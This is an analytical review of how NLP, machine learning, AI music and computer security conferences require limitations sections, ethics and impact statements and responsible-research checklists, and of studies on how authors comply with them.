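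| Code | Papers | Share of all sections |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and Fairness Risks | 453 | 2.8% |
| Potential for Misuse | 246 | 1.5% |
| Societal and Ethical Risks | 228 | 1.4% |
| Privacy and Security Risks | 192 | 1.2% |
| Toxicity Risks | 128 | 0.8% |
| Environmental Impact | 106 | 0.7% |

At most 8.4% of sections mentioned any of these six codes. Authors often described the same facts as technical matters. About 20% of sections said that a method needed a lot of computing power or memory, but fewer than 1% mentioned environmental effects.

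NLP authors could also discuss harm in an ethics section, which the study did not cover, so the low totals do not mean that they ignored it. Those who raised it under "Limitations" often already studied such questions. Papers in human-centred NLP reported societal and ethical risks 5.8 times as often as expected, and papers on ethics, bias and fairness reported privacy and security risks 2.8 times as often as expected.

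Thaeprasit and colleagues give no yearly figures for societal or privacy risks, so their results do not show whether the rule made authors more likely to report them. Yearly figures would not help much, because only about 260 of the 16,067 sections predate the rule. At the overall rates, roughly four of these would mention societal risks and three would mention privacy, so a difference of one or two papers would look like a large change. The researchers also added the codes for both risks to the codebook only after the first round, and did not include them in the accuracy test for individual codes.

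More papers almost certainly now mention such risks in a limitations section, simply because many more papers have one. It is unknown whether those papers would otherwise have mentioned the risks elsewhere.

### How authors soften an admission

Authors have reason to present their limitations gently, since reviewers read the section before deciding on the paper. *REAL ML* (2022), a guide to writing about limitations in machine learning research, attributes researchers' difficulties with the task partly to norms in the field that discourage disclosure and partly to a lack of training. In its list of common problems with reviews, ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers not to copy an author's limitations into the review as reasons to reject, so authors' caution is probably justified.

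Thaeprasit and colleagues looked for signs of softening in the order of the codes. They recorded what came directly before and after each limitation, then shuffled the codes within each paper 2,000 times to estimate the order expected by chance. When a limitation was followed by another kind of content, that content was future work in 40.2% of cases, compared with 32.8% expected by chance, and an explanation of why the limitation was understandable or unavoidable in 19.7%, compared with 17.0%. They call this pattern a "soft landing".

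Authors also tended to report strong results just before a limitation, which the team calls a "preemptive buffer". The pattern was strongest when authors admitted that their method performed worse than others or only slightly better. Strong results preceded 23.3% of these admissions, compared with 9.1% expected by chance.

Both patterns have innocent explanations. Writers naturally describe a problem and then say what could be done about it, and a sentence such as "our method wins on short texts but loses on long ones" is simply an accurate comparison. The study shows that the order is not random, but not what authors intended. The team did not compare the patterns before and after the rule, so there is no evidence that the rule made them more common.

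A more serious problem is that some authors never state the limitation. In 2025, 90 papers (1.4%) had a limitations section that contained no limitation code. In those the researchers checked, limitations appeared only as plans, for example that extending the work beyond two cases "remains an area for future exploration". A reader has to infer that the study covered only those two cases. Software would still count such a paper as complying with the rule.

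Some authors followed a limitation with a remedy they had already tried. When a passage on privacy or security risks led into other content, that content was an attempted remedy in 20% of 80 cases, compared with 7.9% expected by chance. For passages on toxic output, it was 19.3% of 57 cases, compared with 9.0% expected by chance. These numbers are small and include remedies that failed. The requirement to write the section may not have prompted these attempts, because authors may have made them long before writing the paper.

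### What comparison would settle the question

Thaeprasit and colleagues do not claim that the rule changed the kinds of limitations authors report, because large language models spread through the field at about the same time. The rule also changed which authors wrote limitations sections. Fewer than one in ten had written one voluntarily, so the averages could have shifted when the rest started writing them, even if the volunteers kept reporting the same things.

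A better study would compare papers submitted to EMNLP in 2022 with papers submitted in the same months to an NLP venue where the section was still optional. Researchers would need to search each paper's full text for limitations, since some papers would have no dedicated section, and apply the same codebook to every paper.

Some papers submitted to EMNLP 2022 and ACL 2023 had already been reviewed through ACL Rolling Review without a limitations section. Both conferences told authors to add one, and ACL did not allow any other revisions. This unintentionally created a way to study the requirement, because researchers could compare each new section with the unchanged paper to see whether it disclosed something new or repeated what was already there. They would also have to check which limitations came from the reviewers, since the authors had seen their reviews by then. ACL Rolling Review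 does not publish its reviews, so such a study would need the organisers' cooperation.

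## The Responsible NLP checklist, published with papers since 2025

Authors who submit to the main NLP conferences must write a limitations section and fill in the Responsible NLP checklist, which ACL Rolling Review uses for every submission. For most of the checklist's history, only organisers and reviewers saw the answers. The conferences have published them regularly since 2025, so anyone can now see how authors respond to a direct question about risk.

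### Where the checklist came from

Until late 2021, ACL Rolling Review encouraged authors to complete separate checklists on ethics and reproducibility but did not require them to. In *Arr Changes December* (2021), it announced a single compulsory checklist "intended to inform and educate". It also replaced the one ethics question on the review form with three, so that organisers could better decide which papers needed ethics review.

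The program chairs of NAACL 2022 had led the work on the checklist. In NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*, they explained that previous chairs wanted reviewers to flag ethical issues earlier and more consistently. They told authors they could point to the relevant sections of their papers instead of writing long justifications.

The chairs combined three existing lists. Much of the guidance on societal impact, including the remark that many papers will be foundational research without particular applications, comes from the 2021 NeurIPS checklist. The questions on data draw on a proposal in *'Just What do You Think You're Doing, Dave?'* (Rogers, Baldwin and Leins, 2021), which discusses the legal and ethical principles for collecting and sharing text. The third source was the NLP Reproducibility Checklist, which Jesse Dodge and colleagues introduced in 2019 to cover the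 details other researchers need to repeat an experiment. ACL added a question about AI writing assistants for its 2023 conference, soon after the release of ChatGPT.

### What authors have to answer

The checklist has 18 questions in five parts.

| Part | Subject | Questions | One of the topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All papers | 2 | Potential risks of the work |
| B | Code, datasets and models ("artifacts") | 6 | Personal information or offensive content in the data |
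| C | Computational experiments | 4 | Amount of computing used |
| D | Annotators and other participants | 5 | Recruitment and pay |
| E | AI assistants | 1 | Disclosure of their use |

Parts B to E each begin with a question about whether the part applies, such as whether the authors ran experiments. Part A begins with a tick box instead, which brings the total to 23 entries.

Only one question, "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?", is directly about effects on society. Examples in the guidance include disinformation, surveillance, the environmental impact of training huge models, and technology that puts disadvantaged groups at a further disadvantage. The questions about consent, pay and ethics board approval concern how researchers treat participants, which institutional review boards also examine.

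Authors who answer "yes" to a question must say which section of the paper contains the information. Those who answer "no" must explain why or supply what is missing. ACL Rolling Review calls a justified "no" "perfectly acceptable" and does not treat it as grounds for rejection. "Not applicable" is the easiest answer to give because it requires no explanation. NeurIPS requires authors to justify that answer too.

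### Publication and penalties

ACL first published completed checklists with the papers of its 2023 conference. It compared them to the reporting summaries in the journal *Nature* and said the questions were meant to make authors reflect and to establish norms, not to trigger automatic desk rejections. The practice then lapsed. In *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (11 June 2025), ACL Rolling Review announced that EMNLP 2025 and later conferences would publish the checklist of every accepted paper. It hoped to make research more transparent, and thought authors might consider the issues more carefully if they knew other researchers would see their answers.

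Jinnath and Zhao believe that EMNLP authors knew when they submitted that their checklist answers would be published. But the announcement came after the May submission round had begun, so some authors may not have expected the public to read their answers. Nobody has compared published checklists with unpublished ones, so it is unknown whether publication makes authors more careful.

The penalties have become stricter since 2023. Since December 2024, ACL Rolling Review has been able to desk-reject a submission for a badly completed checklist. Its examples of bad completion include misleading answers, "yes" to every question regardless of relevance, and answers without section numbers or justifications. It now lists incorrect, incomplete or misleading checklists among the common reasons for desk rejection.

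Organisers do reject papers over the checklist. According to *ACL 2025 Opens Amid a Deepening Shift in Global NLP Research Participation* (Joanne, 2025), a forum post on the conference's statistics, desk rejections rose by 160% that year. The post attributes 31% of desk rejections to formatting problems, the largest category, 27% to problems with the checklist, and 17% to missing or faulty limitations sections. Authors therefore have a good reason to complete the form properly, but much less reason to discuss risks, since they can answer "no" or "not applicable" without penalty.

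### How authors answered at EMNLP 2025

Jinnath and Zhao, of the University of Aberdeen, collected the checklists of 1,809 papers from the main track of EMNLP 2025 and 1,405 from Findings, a companion publication for accepted papers with a narrower contribution or less exhaustive evaluation. The 3,214 checklists have 23 entries each, for a total of 73,922 responses. Software converted the PDFs to text, and a language model read the tick boxes from images of the pages. The researchers checked 71 of the results by hand against the original checklists and found three errors in 2,911 items, so the data are a very accurate record of what authors ticked.

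In the main track, 58% of responses were "yes", 31% "not applicable" and 11% "no". Authors answered "yes" most often to the questions on limitations, data and experiments, and much less often to those on risks and annotators. Jinnath and Zhao call the share of "yes" answers "compliance". They conclude that authors treat ethics as an afterthought and that 53% dismissed the risks or social impacts of their work.

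The low figure for annotators is weak evidence for this, because a team that employed no annotators has no pay to report and is right to answer "not applicable". A fairer comparison with the questions on experiments would leave out the papers to which a part does not apply.

The 53% also appears to combine "no" and "not applicable" answers. Jinnath and Zhao count 223 "no" answers to the risk question, about 12% of main-track papers, so nearly all of the other 41% or so must be "not applicable". Some authors may have dismissed the question with that answer because it took the least work. Others may have studied something like the grammar of a dead language and seen no path to a harmful use, which the guidance allows for.

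### Whether the answers match the papers

A "yes" is useful only if the passage it refers to answers the question. Jinnath and Zhao linked about 91% of the section references to the text of the papers, but they did not have time to analyse whether that text answered the questions. They noticed that some authors cited the limitations section as their discussion of risks, although it covered only technical details.

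Papers may often answer yes to the checklist's question about risks without discussing any. In the published checklist for one EACL 2026 paper (Batalo, Shimomoto et al., 2026), the answer to that question is the single word "Limitations", which the rules allow. But at most 8.4% of the limitations sections in ACL and EMNLP papers from 2020 to 2025 mentioned a harm. Unless the 2025 papers were very different, most of the 47% that answered yes must have discussed risks elsewhere in the paper or not at all.

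The question on limitations is even less informative. Batalo and colleagues answered it with "This paper has a Limitations section", and so did Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025) in their EMNLP 2025 checklist. The identical wording suggests that the form supplies the sentence. Since organisers reject papers without such a section, nearly every author can answer yes without thinking about the question.

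Other evidence also suggests caution about self-reports. At NeurIPS 2019, authors said they had made their code available for 38.8% of submissions, but at least one reviewer confirmed this for only 27.7% of all submissions. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined more than 1,800 NLP papers from 2023 to 2025 in which people had judged long passages of machine-written text. It found that many left out important aspects of these evaluations, although the checklist had included questions about participants since 2021. The study did not compare the papers with their checklist answers, so it does not show whether authors answered falsely or admitted the omissions.

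### The quality of the explanations

Jinnath and Zhao examined 2,074 "no" answers in parts that the papers' authors had marked as applicable. They classified an explanation as adequate if it had more than ten words. About 45% did not meet this standard, as 721 explanations had between one and ten words and 213 were empty.

Counting words is a poor way to judge an explanation, as they acknowledge. Their appendix gives "The artifacts are used with their original license" as an example explanation for a "no". That sentence would fail because it has only eight words, while a vague one of eleven words would pass. NAACL had also told authors in 2022 that long justifications were unnecessary. The 213 empty answers are better evidence of carelessness, because the rules clearly require authors to write something.

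The risk question had the highest share of empty explanations, at 17.1%, or about 38 papers (2% of the main track). A "no" answer to this question means only that the paper does not discuss risks, though Jinnath and Zhao describe these cases as ones in which authors "claim their work carries no risks" and then fail to explain. Of the 324 "no" answers about AI assistants, only 3.1% had no explanation. Authors may find it easier to write that they used a chatbot to correct their grammar than to explain why they did not discuss harm.

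The clearest sign of haste is that some checklists contain contradictions. In 281 main-track checklists (15.5%), authors said that a part did not apply and then answered yes to a question within it. For example, some said they had not used or created any artifacts, but also said they had documented them. The study's abstract puts the share at 6%, which does not match its detailed results. Most of the contradictions were in the part on code, data and models, where 9.5% of checklists had at least one.

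The form's design is partly responsible. ACL Rolling Review has since moved the checklist to a separate form in which authors can skip parts that do not apply, because the old one was "unnecessarily long and error-prone". This is close to what Jinnath and Zhao recommended, which was to disable the questions in any part that an author has declined. The change should remove most contradictions, but it probably won't make authors think harder about ethics.

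Jinnath and Zhao also found that authors often cited the same few sections for many questions, citing each section more than four times on average in 132 main-track checklists. This makes the answers tedious to verify, but ACL Rolling Review explicitly permits it, and a short paper may well describe its data and experiments in one place. The answers about annotators mostly pointed to sections that authors did not cite elsewhere on the checklist. Jinnath and Zhao interpret this as a sign that ethics is isolated from the rest of the paper, but a paper with one thorough section on how the team recruited, paid and informed its annotators would produce the same pattern.

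The data support the claim that many authors fill in the checklist quickly, but give less support to the claim that they treat the ethics questions in particular as a formality. For every question, more than a quarter of the "no" answers had a brief or empty explanation, and the questions about annotators and about data had similar rates of inadequate explanations. The question on risks is the exception, with few "yes" answers and the most empty explanations. Even there, the study cannot distinguish authors who thought about risks and found none from those who never considered them.

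### What an earlier checklist showed about acceptance

The published checklists cover only accepted papers, so they can't be used to test whether better answers go with better papers. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) could examine this in *Reproducibility in NLP* because they had anonymous answers to the NLP Reproducibility Checklist for 10,405 accepted and rejected submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Authors said whether their papers included items such as the number of training runs, a link to the code or a description of new data. Reviewers saw the answers, but the conferences did not publish them.

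Papers with more "yes" answers had a higher acceptance rate. When Magnusson and colleagues grouped papers by their number of "yes" answers, that number accounted for 53% of the variation in acceptance rates between the groups. The relationship is weaker for individual papers, because grouping averages out most of the differences between them. For a typical item, papers with a "yes" were accepted only 1.6 percentage points more often than papers with a "no".

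The 664 submissions with "yes" for every checklist item did not fit the trend. Their acceptance rate was between 3 and 10 points below average, depending on the conference. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that many of these authors ticked every box to get past the form. The low rate suggests that reviewers judged the papers and gave little weight to the checklist answers.

Reviewers at two of the conferences also rated, from 1 to 5, how easily others could reproduce the work. Papers whose authors said they had provided code scored 0.30 higher than papers whose authors said they had not, but the two groups had nearly the same acceptance rate. For about 60% of papers, most reviewers found the checklist somewhat useful. For 17% most found it very useful, and for 23% most found it not useful.

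None of this shows that the checklist improved the papers. A careful team is likely to record its training runs and write a good paper with or without a form. The number of "yes" answers also depends on the type of research. Papers on linguistic theory and psycholinguistics had far more "not applicable" answers than average, since many of the items concern training models. If reviewers preferred papers about models, "yes" answers and acceptances would be correlated even if the checklist had no effect. Papers with newly collected data had an acceptance rate about five points lower, even when they described the collection process, which suggests that reviewers do prefer some kinds of work.

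Magnusson and colleagues also compared accepted papers from 2020 and 2021 with 50 papers from EMNLP 2018 that researchers had checked by hand before the checklist existed. The later papers reported eight of ten items more often. But the later figures come from authors' own answers, which probably overstate what the papers contain, and an estimate from 50 papers can easily be off by more than ten percentage points. The answers hardly changed over the year for which Magnusson and colleagues had checklists. These results fit an initial improvement followed by stagnation, but they also fit a small improvement that looks larger because authors judged their own papers generously.

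### What a checklist can do even if authors rush it

Some of the checklist's questions can help authors without making them reflect much, which critics overlook when they call it a box-ticking exercise. A doctoral student who learns from the form that a study may need ethics approval can apply for it before the next study. For this reason, ACL Rolling Review advises authors to read the questions before starting a project.

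Many authors probably first see the form when they submit, because it becomes available only after they upload a paper. They then have until 48 hours after the submission deadline to complete it. According to ACL Rolling Review's *Dates and Venues*, those who miss this second deadline risk desk rejection or sanctions. The extra time should make the answers more accurate, but authors can no longer change the paper by then. Someone who realises at that point that the paper does not discuss risks can only admit it on the form. ACL Rolling Review suggests uploading a draft early to open the form while there is still time to revise the paper.

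The checklist can also support enforcement, because an author who gives a false answer has broken a specific rule. But reviewers have little time to look for false answers. In *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026), ACL Rolling Review reported 17,087 submissions and 10,636 reviewers. With 18 checklist questions per submission, that makes more than 300,000 answers in one round. Authors may also put the supporting information in an appendix, which reviewers are not required to read. Ehud Reiter, an NLP researcher, wrote in *Please follow the rules for ARR/ACL papers* (2026) that, in keeping with this rule, he does not look at appendices. Reviewers who do the same will miss any supporting information placed there.

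Organisers can therefore easily check that a form is complete, but not that its answers are true. Jinnath and Zhao propose a minimum word count for explanations, which would add little, since authors can pad their explanations or have a language model write them. Software such as *ConfReady* (2025), which its developers present as a way to help authors reflect, already drafts checklist answers from a paper. Jinnath and Zhao's proposal that reviewers examine the risk answers more closely when the paper itself does not discuss risks is more promising. Requiring an explanation for "not applicable" would also help, because around two-fifths of main-track authors now appear to write nothing in response to the risk question.

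Publishing the checklists lets others study and check them. Magnusson and colleagues had to ask organisers for anonymous data, and recommended publication to make authors more accountable. Jinnath and Zhao could download the checklists with the papers, so other researchers can test the pair's conclusions. A reader who doubts an answer can look up the section it cites.

Publishing the checklists may also influence new researchers. Magnusson and colleagues think checklists may matter most in the long term as guidance for people writing their first papers. Reiter observes that newcomers tend to imitate the papers they read, including those that break the rules, so he wants conferences to enforce their rules. Newcomers can now also read thousands of completed checklists. If most of the risk answers they find are "not applicable" or a one-word reference to another section, they will probably write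 the same.

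## Looser and stricter rules at ICML, FAccT, AI music and security venues

Authors who have nothing to say about risks can tick "not applicable" on the NLP checklist. Other conferences make it easier or harder to avoid discussing risks. ICML requires an impact statement but supplies one that authors can paste in. FAccT, which publishes research on the harms of AI, lets authors leave the statement out. An ethics section is optional at one music conference and compulsory at another. USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, rejects papers that lack an ethics section.

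### ICML's ready-made statement

ICML did not require an impact or ethics section before 2024. In its 2023 guidelines, based on the NeurIPS checklist, ICML only asked authors whether they had discussed potential negative impacts on society. The program chairs for the next conference, Kolter, Heller and colleagues (2023), announced in the post *ICML 2024* that they were setting up an ethics review committee, as ICLR and NeurIPS already had, and that every submission would need an ethics statement. They also promised a "template response" for authors who saw no ethical implications beyond those of machine learning in general.

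In its 2024 call for papers, ICML described the impact statement in the same words NeurIPS had used in 2020, but left out the instruction to discuss both positive and negative outcomes. The statement goes before the references and does not count towards the page limit. Where the ethical and societal implications are "well established when advancing the field", authors can use standard wording, which says that the paper's goal is to advance machine learning and that the work has "many potential societal consequences", none of which the authors feel they must highlight. ICML encouraged authors to consider whether they had more to say, because "this statement will be apparent if the paper is later flagged for ethics review".

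The 2026 call has the same rule but makes a small grammatical correction to the standard wording. Ethics reviewers can comment on a flagged paper but cannot reject it, although the program chairs can in extreme cases. Position papers do not need an impact statement because ICML expects the paper itself to explain the impact.

The standard wording is a reasonable response to what happened at NeurIPS in 2020, when one author in ten opted out and many others wrote a vague paragraph. Someone who proves how fast an algorithm learns may have nothing to say about society. Pasting in two sentences takes seconds, and readers soon learn to skip them. The other statements also become more informative, since an author who chose not to use the standard wording presumably had a reason.

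But ICML offers the wording to everyone. NeurIPS's 2020 stock sentence was for theoretical papers and denied any foreseeable consequence, so it would have been plainly false in a paper on face recognition. With ICML's version, authors acknowledge many consequences and state only how they feel about mentioning them, which is almost impossible to contradict. The condition for using it is also odd, because some of the best-established implications of machine learning are harms, such as biased predictions and loss of privacy. A researcher working on surveillance cameras could argue in good faith that the risks are already well known.

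The warning is probably a weak deterrent, because it matters only if a reviewer flags the paper, and at NeurIPS 2021 flagging was rare and depended a good deal on luck. Ordinary review may be a better check. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, a 2026 study of reviewing at ICML, reproduces that year's review form, which still has a question on societal impact. ICML also tells reviewers that authors "should be rewarded rather than punished" for openness about limitations and harms. A reviewer could therefore object to a pasted statement in a paper that clearly needed more.

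Nobody appears to have published a count of ICML papers that use the standard wording. Software could easily produce one by searching for the exact sentences, but the count would not distinguish theorists who considered the societal consequences of their work from authors who never did.

Some authors don't even paste in standard text. *Tool-Genesis* (2026), a preprint in ICML's format about AI agents that build their own software tools, has only the template's instructions as its impact statement, including the requirement to write one. Software that searched for the heading would still record a statement, although one preprint doesn't show how common this is.

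ICML could keep the opt-out but make it less automatic by requiring authors to add a sentence explaining why the standard wording suits their paper. Some authors would copy a stock reason, as they already do on the NeurIPS checklist, but others would have to think briefly about their own work, which the present rule doesn't require.

### What ICML expects when there is a risk

ICML also has separate rules on research ethics, which it has relaxed. In the 2024 version of ICML's *Publication Ethics*, authors had to explain their decisions and possible remedies "whenever there are risks" associated with the work. The 2025 version covers only risks "directly associated" with the work. Authors must make a reasonable effort to identify these risks and discuss them thoughtfully, but ICML now only encourages them to propose remedies. They don't have to cover speculative uses of general-purpose methods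 comprehensively.

The example about weapons changed in the same way. In 2024 ICML said that a paper on such an application should include recommendations for reducing the risk, but since 2025 it has said that authors "may also suggest" them. The 2026 version of ICML's *Research Ethics* keeps the softer wording. The change protects authors from having to guess at every remote misuse, a common complaint about NeurIPS 2020. It also allows a paper to comply if it describes a serious and direct risk but offers no remedy.

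ICML's copyright rules are stricter than its standard wording suggests. Authors whose datasets contain copyrighted material should "acknowledge and address this in the impact statement". Web text and recorded music contain a lot of such material, so if the rule is read literally, many papers that train large models cannot rely on the standard wording alone. It is unclear whether ICML enforces this.

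For every paper accepted in 2026, ICML is publishing the original submission, the reviews and the authors' replies. Outside researchers will soon be able to compare impact statements before and after review and see whether anyone asked for the changes. Rejected papers will be missing unless their authors agree to publication.

### Hullman's suggestion

Jessica Hullman wrote her 2024 blog post, *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, soon after ICML introduced its rule. She found the standard wording "slightly amusing" because it sounded like what authors would think even without being asked for a statement. She proposed that authors discuss impacts in the related work section and cite scholars who have criticised similar technology.

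She thought this would give authors an earlier start and also help with three other problems. First, authors have little reason to be frank about their own work, but the critics they cite are not under the same pressure to say little. Second, authors do not know how reviewers judge impact statements, but everyone knows what to expect after failing to cite relevant research. Third, machine learning researchers are mostly trained to solve technical problems, so they could read what specialists have said about the social ones and add their own view only where something was missing.

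Priyanka Nanayakkara, who had led the close reading of the NeurIPS statements, read a draft and pointed out that the requirement is based on the assumption that authors are uniquely placed to comment on harms before anyone uses their work. Hullman partly agreed, because authors know the details best. But she saw a contradiction in claiming both that consequences are hard to foresee and that people who have never considered them will describe them well.

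The most damaging objection came from a reader in the comments, who expected authors to paste in citations as they now paste in sentences. Researchers would then rush to write the standard critique of each technique to collect the citations. According to this reader, deep learning papers already tend to cite well-known critiques from around 2020 and ignore better recent ones. Compulsory citations can spread a bad argument through thousands of papers, which is worse than the little time wasted by an empty statement. A really new method may also have no critique to cite.

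Hullman replied that low-risk papers could presumably still leave impacts out, which would limit the damage but not prevent it. Even so, a citation gives reviewers something to check, unlike a vague sentence about fairness. Hullman's suggestion would restore part of the 2018 proposal's requirement for sources, which NeurIPS and ICML did not adopt.

One commenter asked what any of the statements had done "but pad papers with boilerplate", and suggested excusing a random half of NeurIPS papers and comparing their effects on society a year later. That comparison would probably find no difference whether or not statements work, because few papers have a measurable effect on society within a year. Hullman's hypothesis, that authors find the task easier and do it better as part of related work, would be much easier to test. Two groups of graduate students could write about the same paper, each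 under a different set of instructions.

### Responsible AI research and its own harms

Much of the criticism that Hullman wants authors to cite appears at FAccT and three smaller responsible AI conferences (AIES, FORC and EAAMO). In 2023, these conferences asked less of authors than NeurIPS or ACL did. In *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too*, Olteanu, Ekstrand and colleagues (2023) called this a double standard because the idea of disclosing harm had come from the same community. They argued that researchers often assume work on fairness or ethics is beneficial and so do not look for the harm it could do.

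They describe several ways well-meant research can go wrong. A team that makes a harmful system fairer or more transparent may help to legitimise it. A study of bias may assume that the system works and ought to exist, and so distract from the injustice that led to the biased data. Researchers may also recommend practices that hurt people. For example, having crowdworkers label abusive content exposes them to it, and publishing the method may encourage other teams to do the same.

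The argument is convincing up to a point, because describing a method as "fairness" work does not make it safe. But Olteanu and colleagues do not count the "many papers" in the field that they say lack any such reflection, and they do not show that a statement would have prevented any of the harms they list.

They wanted papers on responsible AI to include four things:

- a positionality statement, on how the authors' background and goals shape their approach;
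- ethical considerations, meaning concerns that the authors dealt with during the research;
- limitations of the methods;
- an adverse impact statement, on harm that the work might do after publication.

The crowdworker example shows why Olteanu and colleagues separate ethical considerations from adverse impact. The workers' exposure during the study belongs under ethical considerations, and the risk that others will copy the method belongs under adverse impact. An author with only one heading can easily discuss ethical considerations and forget adverse impact, as many NLP authors did when they reported fair pay and nothing else. Olteanu and colleagues also advise authors to list harms before thinking about remedies, so that they don't mention only the problems they know how to fix.

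Their own article ends with an adverse impact statement, in which they admit that so many requirements could overwhelm researchers or put them off the field. A positionality statement might expose people from marginalised groups to prejudice, or reveal an anonymous paper's authors to reviewers. They also concede that the statements might just repeat the community's existing priorities.

In 2023 FAccT referred authors to the ACM's code of ethics and told them to follow "precepts of ethical research and community norms". FORC encouraged authors to reflect on ethical guidelines, and AIES apparently asked for nothing. EAAMO came closest to what Olteanu and colleagues wanted, because it said papers should discuss ethical impacts and the precautions taken.

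FAccT has since adopted much of the proposal as an option. Its August 2026 author guide allows an extra page for closing statements, including one on ethical considerations and adverse impacts and one on positionality. The first covers concerns that authors "considered and mitigated while conducting the work". This wording is close to that of the 2023 article, which suggests influence, although the guide gives no source. Limitations must go in the main text. Authors should leave out a positionality statement at submission if it would identify them, which addresses the worry about anonymity.

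FAccT requires only one closing statement, which covers generative AI. Authors must say whether or not they used it in writing the paper, even for correcting grammar, and failure to disclose such use is grounds for rejection without review. A discussion of whom the research could hurt is optional. However, reviewers can flag a paper for "potential negative downstream harms", and program chairs weigh its ethical soundness as they do its methods. Authors whose work is obviously risky therefore have a reason to discuss harms. The review process is less likely to prompt that discussion in the papers that worried Olteanu and colleagues, because authors and reviewers may all assume that the work is harmless.

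### Ethics statements in AI music papers

*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) reviews papers from two music conferences with opposite rules. ISMIR, on music information retrieval, gives authors an optional extra page for ethics. NIME, on new musical instruments and interfaces, requires an ethics statement but does not provide a separate page. The review also includes 25 prominent papers on music generation from the previous five years, published under various rules.

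| Papers | Rule | Number reviewed | With a statement | Median words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISMIR 2024 | Optional | 133 | 37 (28%) | 148 |
| NIME 2024 and 2025, papers mentioning AI | Compulsory | 50 | 49 (98%) | Not reported |
| Prominent music generation papers | Varied | 25 | 13 (52%) | 147 |

Barnett and colleagues judged 29 of the 37 ISMIR statements effective, meaning that they described possible ethical implications of the work. Six of the others mentioned only that a review board had approved the study. The remaining two either reported no ethical issues or described where the data came from without discussing the implications. By this fairly generous standard, 22% of ISMIR papers had an effective statement.

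The 29 effective statements named 17 different harms. Thirteen mentioned copyright infringement, and eight mentioned musicians and sound engineers losing their jobs. Job loss appeared in a much larger share of these statements than in general NLP, where ethics statements hardly ever mentioned unemployment. The likely reason is that someone who builds a system that composes songs can easily picture the person it might replace, and may well be a musician too. The conference's rule probably has little to do with the difference. Only three statements mentioned climate, although Barnett and colleagues think it is relevant to most of the papers.

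Nearly all the NIME papers had a statement, but many were a single paragraph on funding, consent and conflicts of interest. Barnett and colleagues present this as mere conformity, but NIME had listed those subjects in its instructions, along with animal welfare and anything else that "helps ethically situate your research". It did not directly ask about effects on society. A few papers went further. One on reviving old AI instruments discussed saving energy and including the people who had built the originals. Others discussed ethics in the main text.

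The most effective statement among the prominent papers, by Thickstun and colleagues, is 1,576 words long. They say they are "certain" that music models can plagiarise, and explain that a model trained mainly on Western music will steer a user's composition towards Western rules. The second point is useful because it connects a fact about the data to an effect on the user. Two of the other statements mention only that the training data was biased, without explaining how.

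Barnett and colleagues' example of an ineffective statement comes from Moûsai, a music generator whose developers had collected about 50,000 songs from Spotify. The developers disclosed this and released the code they used to do it, but they used their ethics statement to argue that the law exempted them and did not consider what the practice meant for the musicians. VampNet's developers trained on hundreds of thousands of scraped songs and wrote no ethics statement.

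Only two of the 13 statements in prominent papers discussed copyright infringement, and one of those was Moûsai's. Barnett and colleagues suspect that companies are wary of admitting the possibility, since 20 of the 25 papers had at least one author from industry. This would fit the earlier worry that company researchers play down risks that could lead to lawsuits. The samples are small, though, and the team picked nine of the 25 papers itself. The team also judged for itself which statements were effective, and one of the three it recommends as models comes from a paper by two of its members.

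Barnett and colleagues want audio conferences to make the extra page compulsory, publish good examples, and perhaps collect the statements a week before the paper deadline. They also want NeurIPS to replace what they call a "long and tedious checklist" that readers never see. Their results support good instructions more than compulsion. NIME's rule produced a statement in almost every paper, but authors wrote about what the conference had listed. A compulsory page at ISMIR would probably have the same result unless the organisers asked specifically about harm.

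### Security conferences and compulsory sections

Computer security researchers probe real systems for weaknesses, so their work can hurt people who never agreed to take part. Several controversies have pushed their conferences towards formal rules. In one, researchers from the University of Minnesota deliberately submitted flawed code to the Linux operating system without permission. IEEE S&P drew public protest when it accepted the resulting paper for its 2021 conference.

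*Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski et al., 2026) traced ethics rules through 99 calls for papers from the four leading security conferences. USENIX Security first mentioned research ethics in 2013, NDSS in 2015, and IEEE S&P and CCS in 2017. From 2022, some of these conferences set up ethics committees. In 2025, USENIX Security became the first of the four to require an ethics section in every paper, and it allowed an extra page for it.

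Authors were already writing more about ethics before any of these conferences required a section on it. Hantke and colleagues searched papers for terms such as "ethical concerns" and found almost none until the late 2000s. By 2024 such terms appeared in 22.3% of papers at the four conferences. The researchers caution that growth in fields that study people could explain part of the rise. A comparison of papers from before and after 2025 would have to account for this earlier rise.

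The requirement surprised many authors. Hantke and colleagues report a rejection rate of over 20% in the first cycle, primarily for missing ethics sections. Rejection is the harshest penalty for omitting this section at any of the conferences compared here, and it affected authors who had overlooked the rule as well as those who had ignored an ethical problem.

By 2026, both USENIX Security and IEEE S&P required a titled ethics section in every paper. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) compared the rules of six security conferences and found no others that did. CCS and NDSS expect a section in some cases, while the EuroS&P and AsiaCCS guidelines cover ethics in only a sentence or two. All six can reject a paper that does not deal with ethics adequately. USENIX Security has the most detailed rules. Its authors must identify who is affected, weigh benefits against harms,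 explain why they went ahead, and either describe how they reduced the harms or list the ones that remain.

Hantke and colleagues interviewed ten senior and ten junior researchers about these rules. More than half said that ethics sections helped them to reflect. One had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security 2025 than for any other conference, and now uses that section as a starting point for new papers. One interviewee said that the papers with the most ethical problems come from authors who do not realise that ethics applies to them. That is a strong reason to make the section compulsory, because those authors could skip an optional one.

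One program chair, however, reported that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it", mainly because of the strict enforcement. Two junior researchers had copied text from other papers or had a language model write the section. A senior researcher compared the policy to strict password rules, which led people to reuse passwords and made accounts less safe. Six interviewees said that some work, such as pure cryptography, hardly needs an ethics section, and some researchers in these areas did not know what to write. ICML's standard wording would help them, but it would also let everyone else skip the discussion.

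Half of the interviewees also complained that the guidelines change every year. An author who moves a rejected paper to another conference may have to rewrite the ethics section to suit different rules. One interviewee had seen one leading conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. Most liked the idea of a single ethics board for all four conferences but doubted that it could work, and some suggested a shared body to set general principles. Several would have preferred a checklist like the one at NeurIPS, which Barnett and colleagues want to abolish. Researchers seem to notice the drawbacks of the system they have more than those of the alternative.

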